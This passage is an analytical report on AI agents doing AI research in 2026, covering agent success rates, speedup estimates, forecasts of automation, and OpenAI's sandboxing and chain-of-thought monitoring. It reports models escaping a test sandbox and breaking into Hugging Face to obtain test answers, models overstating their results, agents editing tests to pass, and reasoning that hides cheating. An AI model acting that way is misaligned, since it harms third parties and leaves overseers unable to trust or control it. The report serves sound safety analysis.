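An improvement of this size can change which tasks are worth delegating. For example, a researcher might have a three-hour task for which she needs 15 minutes to write the instructions and 30 minutes to check the result. If a failed attempt is worthless to her, an agent with a 23 per cent success rate saves her an average of 41 minutes of work, but she spends 45 on instructions and checking, so she would do better to do the task herself. At 46 per cent, the agent saves her about 83 minutes, and she would have good reason to delegate every task of this kind. The number of agents running would then grow much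 faster than their success rate.

Researchers learn which jobs to hand over, which also makes the rise harder to interpret. OpenAI warned that they may have changed what they delegate, so better models and better choices could both have contributed. The effect of better choices could be large. For example, if an agent succeeds at 79 per cent of one kind of task and 25 per cent of another, raising the easier kind from a fifth of its work to half would lift its overall success rate from about 36 per cent to 52 per cent, even if the agent never improved.

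The direction of the bias is unclear from OpenAI's other findings. Agents did more run monitoring over the year, and they are good at it, which would raise the average success rate. But OpenAI also reports that researchers increasingly delegated higher-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower success within each band if the tasks also became harder in ways that the time estimate misses. OpenAI could separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks by giving the October agents a fixed set of tasks from March, with the code as it stood then.

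The September and November figures aren't directly comparable either. In September, OpenAI reported that success had generally increased from January to July across several levels of difficulty. It counted tasks that agents finished with human help as successes and reported the interventions alongside. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison, so a jump or dip between the two sets of figures could come from the change of method alone.

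Both reports also leave out work that researchers never give to an agent. If researchers delegated 30 per cent of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents finished 46 per cent of those alone, agents would be completing about 14 per cent of all such tasks without help. Anthropic estimates that its AI model Claude led 26 per cent of all the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Because Anthropic counts different work and allows supervision, its figure doesn't show whether its agents are better or worse than OpenAI's.

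### Why run monitoring is easier than inference code

Success rates varied widely around the average depending on the kind of work, which OpenAI acknowledged by subtitling its November report "The jagged frontier". Between 1 August and 18 October, it estimated that agents succeeded without help at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

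A training run continuously produces measurements, such as the model's error rate and the temperature of the chips. An agent can compare them with earlier runs every few minutes, all night. Many of the problems are familiar, such as a machine that stops responding or an error rate that jumps, and the agent alerts someone or restarts the run from a saved copy.

Inference code must divide a large model among many chips and keep them all busy while serving thousands of requests without mixing them up. A version that works for one request may run out of memory at a thousand, and a small numerical error may make the model's answers slightly worse without causing a crash. An agent often can't find such faults without testing the code on many expensive chips under realistic demand. These difficulties probably explain much of the low success rate, though OpenAI's engineers may also be giving agents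 unusually hard tasks in this area.

The 79 per cent success rate for monitoring may overstate how well the agents detect faults, because a healthy run needs no action. If 80 per cent of monitoring tasks involved runs without a fault, an agent that always reported that everything was fine would be right 80 per cent of the time without catching a single fault. OpenAI's agents are surely doing better than that, since researchers keep using them, but the success rate doesn't show how many real faults they catch. It would be more useful to know the share of faults that agents notice and the share of their alarms that are false.

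The 25 per cent figure for complex inference coding tasks covers only those that agents finished without help. The other 75 per cent includes any that they finished after an engineer corrected them, and some of those may have saved the engineer a good deal of time. The summary line in Udinmwen's article that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks" can therefore make the agents look worse than they are.

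The gap still matters for an automated researcher because a research project usually needs several kinds of work. An agent that monitors experiments well can't finish a project by itself if it also has to write fast inference code and fails at that three times out of four. Someone who understands the code has to step in and repair it, so OpenAI would need to keep experts in the areas where its agents are weakest, even if the agents could handle most of the other work.

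### What OpenAI's researchers said

The complaints about "AI slop" in OpenAI's interviews apply even to some tasks that the classifier would count as successes. An agent may write code that passes every test but repeats the same function in five places, or a report that doesn't state the right conclusion until the ninth page. A success rate doesn't measure the time a researcher then spends cleaning up the code or finding the conclusion.

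These criticisms deserve more weight than praise from the same people would, because OpenAI's staff have a stake in its products' success and the company had little to gain by publishing their complaints.

The sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but a sample can easily miss a small contribution from agents. If agents had supplied one idea in ten, a random sample of ten ideas would include none of theirs about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The interviews are therefore good evidence that people supplied most of the ideas behind the model, but much weaker evidence that agents supplied none.

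Codex helped to generate insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining was a likely place for agents to start contributing ideas, because researchers can score many changes to it within hours or days by measuring how well a small model predicts text. An agent can propose twenty changes, test them all and keep the two that work, which takes much less judgement than choosing a new direction for the laboratory.

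"Helped to generate" could describe different contributions, though. Codex might have proposed a method nobody had considered, or it might have run many experiments in which a researcher then noticed a pattern. In the second case the insight is the researcher's, even if she would never have had it without the agent. A team could keep better track by recording each idea, and who or what proposed it, before anyone knows whether it will work. People asked months later tend to remember a successful idea as their own.

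The change between the two models is still the most interesting part of the interviews, because it suggests that agents had begun to contribute to the thinking as well as the coding, at least in one area. The researcher who had "no confidence" in keeping an edge over the agents in ideas was making a forecast, and one person's forecast is weak evidence. But this researcher works with the agents and would have reason to hope the forecast is wrong.

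### Whether OpenAI has built its research intern

OpenAI defines an intern as one who does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a few days. The published figures support the company's claim well for shorter tasks. Researchers gave agents real tasks every day, many of them several hours long, and the agents finished a substantial number.

The definition also allows a good deal of help, so the unassisted success rate is a stricter test than OpenAI needs to pass. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If a similar pattern held in October, the 35 per cent of tasks that agents finished alone would imply an overall success rate above 70 per cent. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI had changed its method in the meantime, but it suggests that agents working with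 a researcher, as most human interns do, may succeed about twice as often as agents working alone.

A researcher's intervention can be as small as typing "use the newer dataset" or as large as rewriting half of the agent's code. If most interventions are small, OpenAI's agents already work much like capable interns, but if most are large, researchers are doing much of the work themselves. OpenAI would have to report how many minutes people spend on each task to show which is closer to the truth.

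OpenAI's claim is weakest for tasks that take a few days. The text of its September report gives no success rate, assisted or unassisted, for tasks longer than eight hours, and the figures that The Rundown AI and EconoTimes took from the November report also stop at eight hours. A task of three working days takes 24 hours, three times that limit. OpenAI did not explain which of its measurements showed that agents could do tasks lasting a few days.

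A rough calculation suggests what the missing rate might be. In October the odds of unassisted success (successes divided by failures) were 0.85 for tasks of two to four hours and 0.54 for tasks of four to eight hours, so doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds by about 0.63. The results below assume that each further doubling multiplies the odds by either 0.63 or 0.50, the steeper decline found in the March figures.

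| Estimated human time | March | October | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | OpenAI's estimate |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | OpenAI's estimate |
| 8 to 16 hours | 7% | 25% | Extrapolation |
| 16 to 32 hours | 4% | 18% | Extrapolation |

On this calculation, agents in October would have finished without help a little under a fifth of tasks lasting two to four working days. The two extrapolated rows could be far off, because each column extends a line through only two points. The true rates would be lower if long tasks need kinds of judgement that short ones don't, and higher if researchers gave agents only the long tasks that suited them, such as a large but routine rewrite of old code.

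A success rate of 18 per cent would meet OpenAI's definition, which requires only that the system can do some tasks of this length. A handful of well-documented examples would also meet it. But most people would expect an intern to usually complete a three-day assignment, and a rate of 18 per cent would fall short of that. OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible by its own definition, but outsiders can't confirm the part about multi-day tasks from the success rates it has reported.

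The gap may have arisen innocently, because few researchers were giving agents multi-day tasks by July. If OpenAI applied its September rule to those tasks, it would have needed at least 50 sessions and 50 users to plot a point on the chart. But if multi-day tasks were that rare, OpenAI had few cases on which to base its announcement.

OpenAI could have tested the claim more directly by choosing, for example, 60 well-defined research tasks in advance and having skilled researchers do some of them to check that they took a few days. It could then have given all 60 to the agents and published every outcome, along with how much time people spent helping. If the agents completed 30 of the 60, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 37 and 63 per cent. Even with that uncertainty, the result would be a much better basis for judging the intern than any success rate on tasks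 that take a day or less.

In November, OpenAI renewed its proposal that AI laboratories publish indicators of recursive self-improvement and said it would keep tracking its own. OpenAI gave no date for the next update, according to EconoTimes.

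## Whether the agents make AI research faster

OpenAI's agents were running for eleven times as long per researcher by October 2026, but its research may not have sped up as much. In September the company warned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of agent activity, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. Agents that speed up one part of a project can save at most the time that part used to take.

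Let f be the share of the work that agents speed up, and s the factor by which they speed it up. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) for the part that has not changed and f/s for the rest, so the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. In a 100-hour project, researchers might spend 60 hours writing code, debugging and watching runs (f = 0.6), and 40 choosing the question, interpreting results and arguing about them. If agents do the first part ten times as fast (s = 10), it takes 6 hours and the whole project takes 46, a speedup of about 2.2. Even infinitely fast agents would leave the other 40 hours, so the speedup can never exceed 2.5.

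After the change, those 40 hours make up 87 per cent of the project. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of its own researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Doubling the agents' speed to s = 20 raises the overall gain only from 2.2 to 2.3. Extending their help to another tenth of the work instead, so that f = 0.7, raises it to 2.7.

The formula also helps interpret some of the more striking figures on AI-written code. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos increased the amount of code its staff merged eightfold. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cited that figure in July with the same caution about counting code that OpenAI later gave. If writing code took 30 per cent of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, her work as a whole would be about 1.36 times as fast, and even that assumes all the extra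 code was worth having.

A laboratory can, however, raise f by reorganising its work around what agents do well. A team that used to spend a week debating which of 20 training settings to try could have agents test all 20 on small models, then discuss only the best three. Agents would then be doing some of the work that used to need human judgement. If changes like this raised f from 0.6 to 0.8, the speedup with s = 10 would rise to about 3.6 and the ceiling to 5.

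This reply is strongest for questions that small experiments can answer. It is weaker when the answer requires a large training run, or when nobody knows what to measure. Running experiments instead of reasoning through a problem also uses more chips.

### Computing power as a second limit

A laboratory with enough chips to run 100 experiments a month gains little from agents that can prepare 500, because most of the 500 will wait in a queue. The agents can still help the laboratory choose better experiments or find bugs before they run.

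Economists commonly represent this by writing research output as L^a × C^(1−a), where L is the effective amount of research labour, C is computing power and a is a number between 0 and 1. If C stays fixed, increasing L raises output by a smaller proportion. In another July note, METR (2026) guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before AI doubled the overall pace of research and development. That guess corresponds to an a of about 0.55, so making researchers ten times as productive would make research about 3.6 times as fast under this formula.

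The two formulas give different results for very good agents. Under Amdahl's law the gain has a ceiling, while under the second formula it keeps growing, though ever more slowly. The difference depends on whether one input can substitute for another. Labour can partly make up for a lack of chips if a clever analysis can replace a compute-heavy experiment, but not if every idea needs a large run before anyone will believe it.

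Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, thinks recent evidence has already ruled out the most pessimistic version of the argument. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he points to an estimated doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic, which limits on computing power did not prevent. He still thinks a shortage of chips could plausibly become a limit a bit later. He also raises the possibility that many better algorithms only emerge, or only help, at larger scales of training, in which case research would slow whenever a laboratory could not keep enlarging its training runs.

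### OpenAI's experiments and capability index

OpenAI's most direct sign of faster research is the number of experiments each active experimenter runs. This number rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with wider use of Codex, but also that its computing power had grown significantly since 2025.

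That caveat is serious because, if each experimenter had twice as many chips and ran twice as many experiments of the same size, the agents might have done nothing more than keep the new chips in use. A ten-minute test also counts the same as a week-long training run, so the count would rise if researchers switched to smaller experiments. OpenAI could address both problems by reporting how many experiments of a given size its researchers complete per unit of computing power, and how many of those experiments lead to a change in a model.

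OpenAI ECI, the capability index in OpenAI's November report, is more relevant because it measures the models that the research produces. Its name follows that of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time.

The usual difficulty in comparing models over time is that old benchmarks become too easy and new ones have no scores for old models. Epoch AI's index deals with this by estimating a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark together. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

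score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

where k sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If k(C − D) is 1 the score is 73 per cent, and if it is 3 the score is 95 per cent. A fitting program then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took some of each one's tests.

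Faster research would make the best models' scores on such an index rise more quickly, but other causes can do the same. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, apparently beginning when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Agents did little of the laboratories' research at that time, so the new way of training reasoning models is a much more likely cause. Epoch AI also warned that the acceleration may be weaker on tasks where correct answers are harder to verify. A faster rise in OpenAI ECI would therefore be good evidence that OpenAI's models were improving faster on benchmarks, but only indirect evidence that its agents were the reason.

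An index can also miss differences that matter in practice. Epoch AI tests models on jobs from its own office, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models met about 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch AI tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two models were roughly level on Epoch AI's capability index.

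### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most closely examined case of such a bend is at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It used internal data that outsiders had not seen before, including measurements from training, benchmark scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff.

METR used AECI, Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Rundown AI gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the old rate, progress that used to take Anthropic about 23 months would take 12.

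METR also considered other evidence and judged that, overall, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It attributed most of the increase to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. He also explains that the acceleration was hard to see from outside because Anthropic's record, judged by public models alone, could be read as a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend.

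The finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising faster looks solid, since even the low end of the interval is a 50 per cent increase. The comparison period also includes the first year of reasoning models, so their arrival alone can't explain the change.

The cause is less certain because METR could not run a controlled experiment, which would need a second Anthropic with the same staff and chips but no AI help. Instead, METR had to judge how much of the change came from more computing power, larger reinforcement-learning runs or other improvements that people would have made anyway. Anthropic could also have become better at raising benchmark scores in particular, in which case the index would rise more than research improved.

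Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted this evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the evidence was open to several interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers remained quite uncertain.

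Amdahl's law gives a rough check on the result. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. To achieve that, agents would have to speed up at least 41 per cent of the work, even if they did that part instantly. Anthropic estimated that Claude led only 26 per cent of its research and development in August. If agents sped up only that share, overall progress could be at most 1.35 times as fast. The two estimates are compatible if Claude also saves people much time on work that it does not lead, which is likely. Claude may also have led more of the work by October. But the estimates make it unlikely that most of Anthropic's research was going on as it always had.

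None of this evidence measures the speedup at OpenAI. The two companies compete closely and use agents in similar ways, so a large speedup at one makes a speedup at the other more plausible. But the size of one company's speedup is a poor guide to the size of the other's, because it depends on each company's models, its chips and how its staff delegate work.

### Three tests of research ability

Other outside researchers have asked a narrower question, whether agents can do a research project from beginning to end. In October 2026 Epoch AI published the first results of InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can discover a training method as good as one that people had recently found. Owen and Bye (2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) chose a human-written paper that the models had never seen, on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself by using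 its earlier mistakes. The agents had to find their own improvement, and Epoch AI compared their gain with that of the human method.

If the human method raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, an agent whose method raised it to 55 would have achieved half the gain. None of the models without prior knowledge of the human method came near half. In the full report, published under the same title (Owen 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't match the human method, and both had prior knowledge of it, so their results don't show whether they could have discovered it.

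The test is valuable because it requires a new idea and measures it by experiment rather than by opinion. It is also demanding, because published methods are the ones that worked, and an ordinary researcher trying to improve training with the same budget might not match one either. A result based on a single paper could look quite different with another.

Kirgis and colleagues had tried a different approach in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already studied in unpublished work, and asked those researchers to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both studies. A second model in a different set-up failed in the same ways. The work came from CRUX, a Princeton project. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), CRUX members wrote down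 their predictions before the agents started, which guards against deciding afterwards that the outcome had been obvious.

People who have spent months on a question know which mistakes are easy to make, so they are unusually good judges of other work on it, but they may also be unsympathetic to an approach unlike their own. Two studies is also a very small sample. An agent whose work deserved acceptance half the time would still have both studies rejected a quarter of the time. The way the agents failed, which the second model repeated, is more informative than the number of rejections.

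METR's tests of public models give the most favourable results for AI. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. They now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

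The models did worse on METR's tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff did not consider any of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on tasks that call for judgement, however.

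### How the results fit together

| Evidence | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic, November 2026 | Rate of improvement in benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Gain from a training method the model invented | 15 and 2 per cent of the human method's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026 | Two complete studies, judged by the original researchers | Both rejected |
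| METR, public models, November 2026 | Length of checkable tasks completed half the time | Up to 27 hours |

A laboratory can double its pace even if none of its agents can carry out a whole study. In the 100-hour project, the 2.2-fold speedup came entirely from engineering, and people did all the choosing and interpreting. The agents in the July study had roughly the abilities needed for that kind of speedup. They could build and run the experiments, but they did not produce good research.

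The pattern also fits reinforcement learning's tendency to improve easily scored abilities fastest. The models still did badly on Epoch AI's October test, which had a clear score at the end. Such a score helps a model choose between ideas it has already had, but the model still has to come up with a good one, and it can't try very many when each trial takes hours of computing.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were also older than the unreleased systems in METR's assessment of Anthropic, and a difference of a few months matters when time horizons double in less than four months. The weak results from July and October are therefore better evidence of which abilities lag than of how far they lag at the end of the year.

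The largest unexplained gap is between METR's time horizons and the work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's own estimates of unassisted success put its agents' 50 per cent horizon in October at a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a critic of fast forecasts, compared the two at a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. An extrapolation of METR's results to the best models of 1 September gave 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI, which therefore comes to about 12 minutes. Extending the line through OpenAI's two October success rates gives roughly 15 minutes, close to his estimate.

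Naam concludes that real work is much messier than benchmarks and that forecasters should stop relying on them. He is right that real work is messier, since an OpenAI researcher may leave out much of what the agent needs to know, while a benchmark task comes with complete instructions and a known solution. But the comparison overstates the gap in ability, because some of the jobs researchers delegate may be impossible for anyone, and a few per cent of such jobs can greatly shorten an 80 per cent horizon. Naam acknowledges this objection, among others, in an addendum. Still, the messy tasks are the relevant ones for judging whether research at OpenAI is faster.

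### Forecasts of full automation

The most prominent independent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, the group sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI and no human researchers over the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

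The forecasters took several routes to their dates:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup from AI | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speedup per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
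| Extending researchers' own reports of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of it goes back to data from one company. METR's report influenced the update most, and the 1.7-fold speedup is Lifland and colleagues' interpretation of that report. If the true pace were 1.3 times the old one, the bottom of METR's range, AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.24, and the forecasts that depend on the 1.7 figure would move to later dates.

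Under the forecasters' earlier model, a speedup this large by November had a less than 4 per cent chance, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. Such a surprise can mean either that the model was wrong or that the new measurement is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that the model was wrong. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the main result.

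Davidson also thinks full automation is closer than he had believed, because AI is better at research and improving faster than he knew. He changed his view less on whether progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of chips could still prevent it.

OpenAI's date of March 2028 now looks cautious beside these forecasts. OpenAI promises to have an AI researcher that works under human supervision by then. The AI Futures Project thinks a stronger system, one that would make the best human researchers unnecessary, will probably exist some months earlier.

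The two sets of task-length data imply very different systems by that month. If METR's 27-hour horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best models of March 2028 would complete half of all checkable tasks that take a person about 590 hours, or 15 working weeks. OpenAI's success rates imply that the horizon on its own researchers' tasks rose from about 50 minutes in March 2026 to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. At that pace, it would reach about 23 hours, or three working days, by March 2028. Both calculations extend short trends a long way. An agent that finishes half of its three-day assignments alone would be a better research intern, but OpenAI would still need people to do much of what it expects from an automated researcher.

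## Safety limits on the work and the dispute over pursuing it

The longer an agent works alone, the more damage it can do before anyone notices. A system that runs for weeks therefore needs safeguards that don't depend on a person watching every step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes three kinds: alignment training, which makes harmful actions less likely; security measures, which limit what a model can reach; and monitoring, which should catch harmful behaviour that still occurs.

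The main security measure is the sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run code but can't reach other systems. The agent in the learning-rate experiment needs the training code, the test questions and some chips. It doesn't need the open internet or other teams' files, so a sandbox would block access to them. If the agent misunderstands its instructions, any damage should stay inside the sandbox.

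Research constantly creates reasons to make exceptions to this arrangement. An agent investigating a strange result may have good reasons to install new software or read a colleague's data, and each exception makes the agent more useful but less contained. Since July 2026 OpenAI has required stronger isolation for code that models write. It has also designed its networks so that a breach at one point should not be enough to reach the internet. It is investing in using its own models to test these barriers with simulated attacks, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon.

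### Why a model's written reasoning is useful evidence

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make a slow program pass a speed test. The agent could improve the program or relax the test's time limit. Changing the limit may look like ordinary editing, but the agent's written reasoning may contain a sentence such as "it would be easier to change the test". A second model that reads the reasoning can flag the change. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

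OpenAI tries not to score this reasoning in training, because penalizing mentions of cheating could teach a model to hide its cheating. The model could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and training might reinforce either behavior.

Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gave two further reasons why the method worked: today's language models are built so that they have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and they struggled to keep information out of it even when told to. Korbak works at OpenAI, but the idea has support across the industry. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include Pachocki and researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommended more research into the method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour.

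The theory itself implies a gap. Pachocki explains that a model may have bad tendencies it can act on without writing out any reasoning, and nothing in its training would make it write those tendencies down.

OpenAI has also accidentally broken its own rule against scoring models' reasoning during training. In May 2026 it disclosed that this had happened with some released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *AI News*, a post on the community site Skool. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor. But a large training run can use many scoring programs, and the rule is broken if any of them reads more of the model's output than it should.

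### Why the method is weakening

Pachocki gives three causes for relying less on this monitoring, and each weakens a different part of the method. One is that reasoning is mixed with messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unscored. For example, when an agent writes a plan for four subagents, the text is partly its own reasoning and partly instructions. OpenAI has to supervise many such messages, which may put pressure on the reasoning too.

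Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, which undermines Korbak's point that they were bad at holding information back. Better pretraining also lets them do more without written reasoning, so fewer tasks are hard enough to force them to write it out.

An automated researcher would make all of these problems worse, because it would consist of many capable agents exchanging messages for weeks. Korbak had also warned in November 2025 of a shift to models that reason in their internal numbers instead of in words. A company might choose such a design because it was faster or more capable, but would then be unable to read most of the model's reasoning.

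OpenAI's newer monitoring therefore uses more than the written reasoning. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Several stages help because false alarms add up. If a detector gave one false alarm per million tokens, and 1,000 agents each produced ten million tokens a day, it would raise 10,000 false alarms daily.

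When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default, since an agent can do a lot while people are still working out what it is doing.

The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, monitored agents could therefore do about 17 per cent less work (1 − 1/1.2). In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on 22 October, METR reported gaps in the monitoring OpenAI had in place on 21 July, and wrote that the company was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began.

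### The July incident and the pause

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks in order to measure what they could do.

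The models got out of the test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites the state's figures for the incident, which are about 700 agents and roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

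By OpenAI's account, the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and nothing suggests they had a wider plan. Such focus is still a bad sign for automated research, where agents will also spend days trying to improve a score. A person who sets such a task can't list every unacceptable way of doing it and has to rely on the agent to recognise most of them.

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, prioritizing safety and alignment work. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

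Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was continuing smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products during the pause, while its largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold. Most of the chips that researchers could no longer use for Astra went to other models.

The pause lasted only two weeks, but it stopped some of OpenAI's most valuable work, and the company acknowledged great cost and delay. The timing is less reassuring, because OpenAI paused after its models had attacked another company, and its safety rules are meant to prompt such a decision before anyone is harmed.

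### Astra and the Preparedness Framework

The restrictions on Astra in August came closer to that purpose, because they followed from an evaluation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and the steps the company must take when a model reaches them. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

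On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It required its strictest security for all work with the model, and monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools. Some training and evaluations already met the new standard, but a significant number of jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments.

About four weeks later, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI (2026) confirmed the Critical rating for cybersecurity and called Astra its most capable broadly deployed model. The rating led OpenAI to add safeguards but did not keep the model from the public for long.

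The framework also covers AI self-improvement, the ability most relevant to an automated researcher. The April 2025 version sets two thresholds for it. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The evidence for this would be either a superhuman research agent or several months in which a generation of progress took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The framework then calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

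A fivefold speedup is a very high threshold. METR judged in November that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in a period beginning in March 2024. By Amdahl's law, research can't go five times as fast until agents do at least 80 per cent of the work, even if they do their part instantly. A laboratory could therefore improve its models three or four times as fast as in 2024, with much less time to test each one, and still be below the Critical speed.

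OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, below High for self-improvement in the model's system card. Its later announcement of a research intern doesn't by itself contradict that rating, since an intern is worth less than an experienced engineer. But the researchers who would give up 40 per cent of their team for agents valued the agents more highly. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without, each of the 60 has help worth two thirds of a colleague. The survey question was hypothetical, but that value is fairly close to the High threshold.

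OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. One useful change would be to set intermediate levels for self-improvement, so that stricter controls applied once the pace of research doubled or tripled, before a model reached the Critical level.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Bonta argues that this broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. No court has ruled on these allegations.

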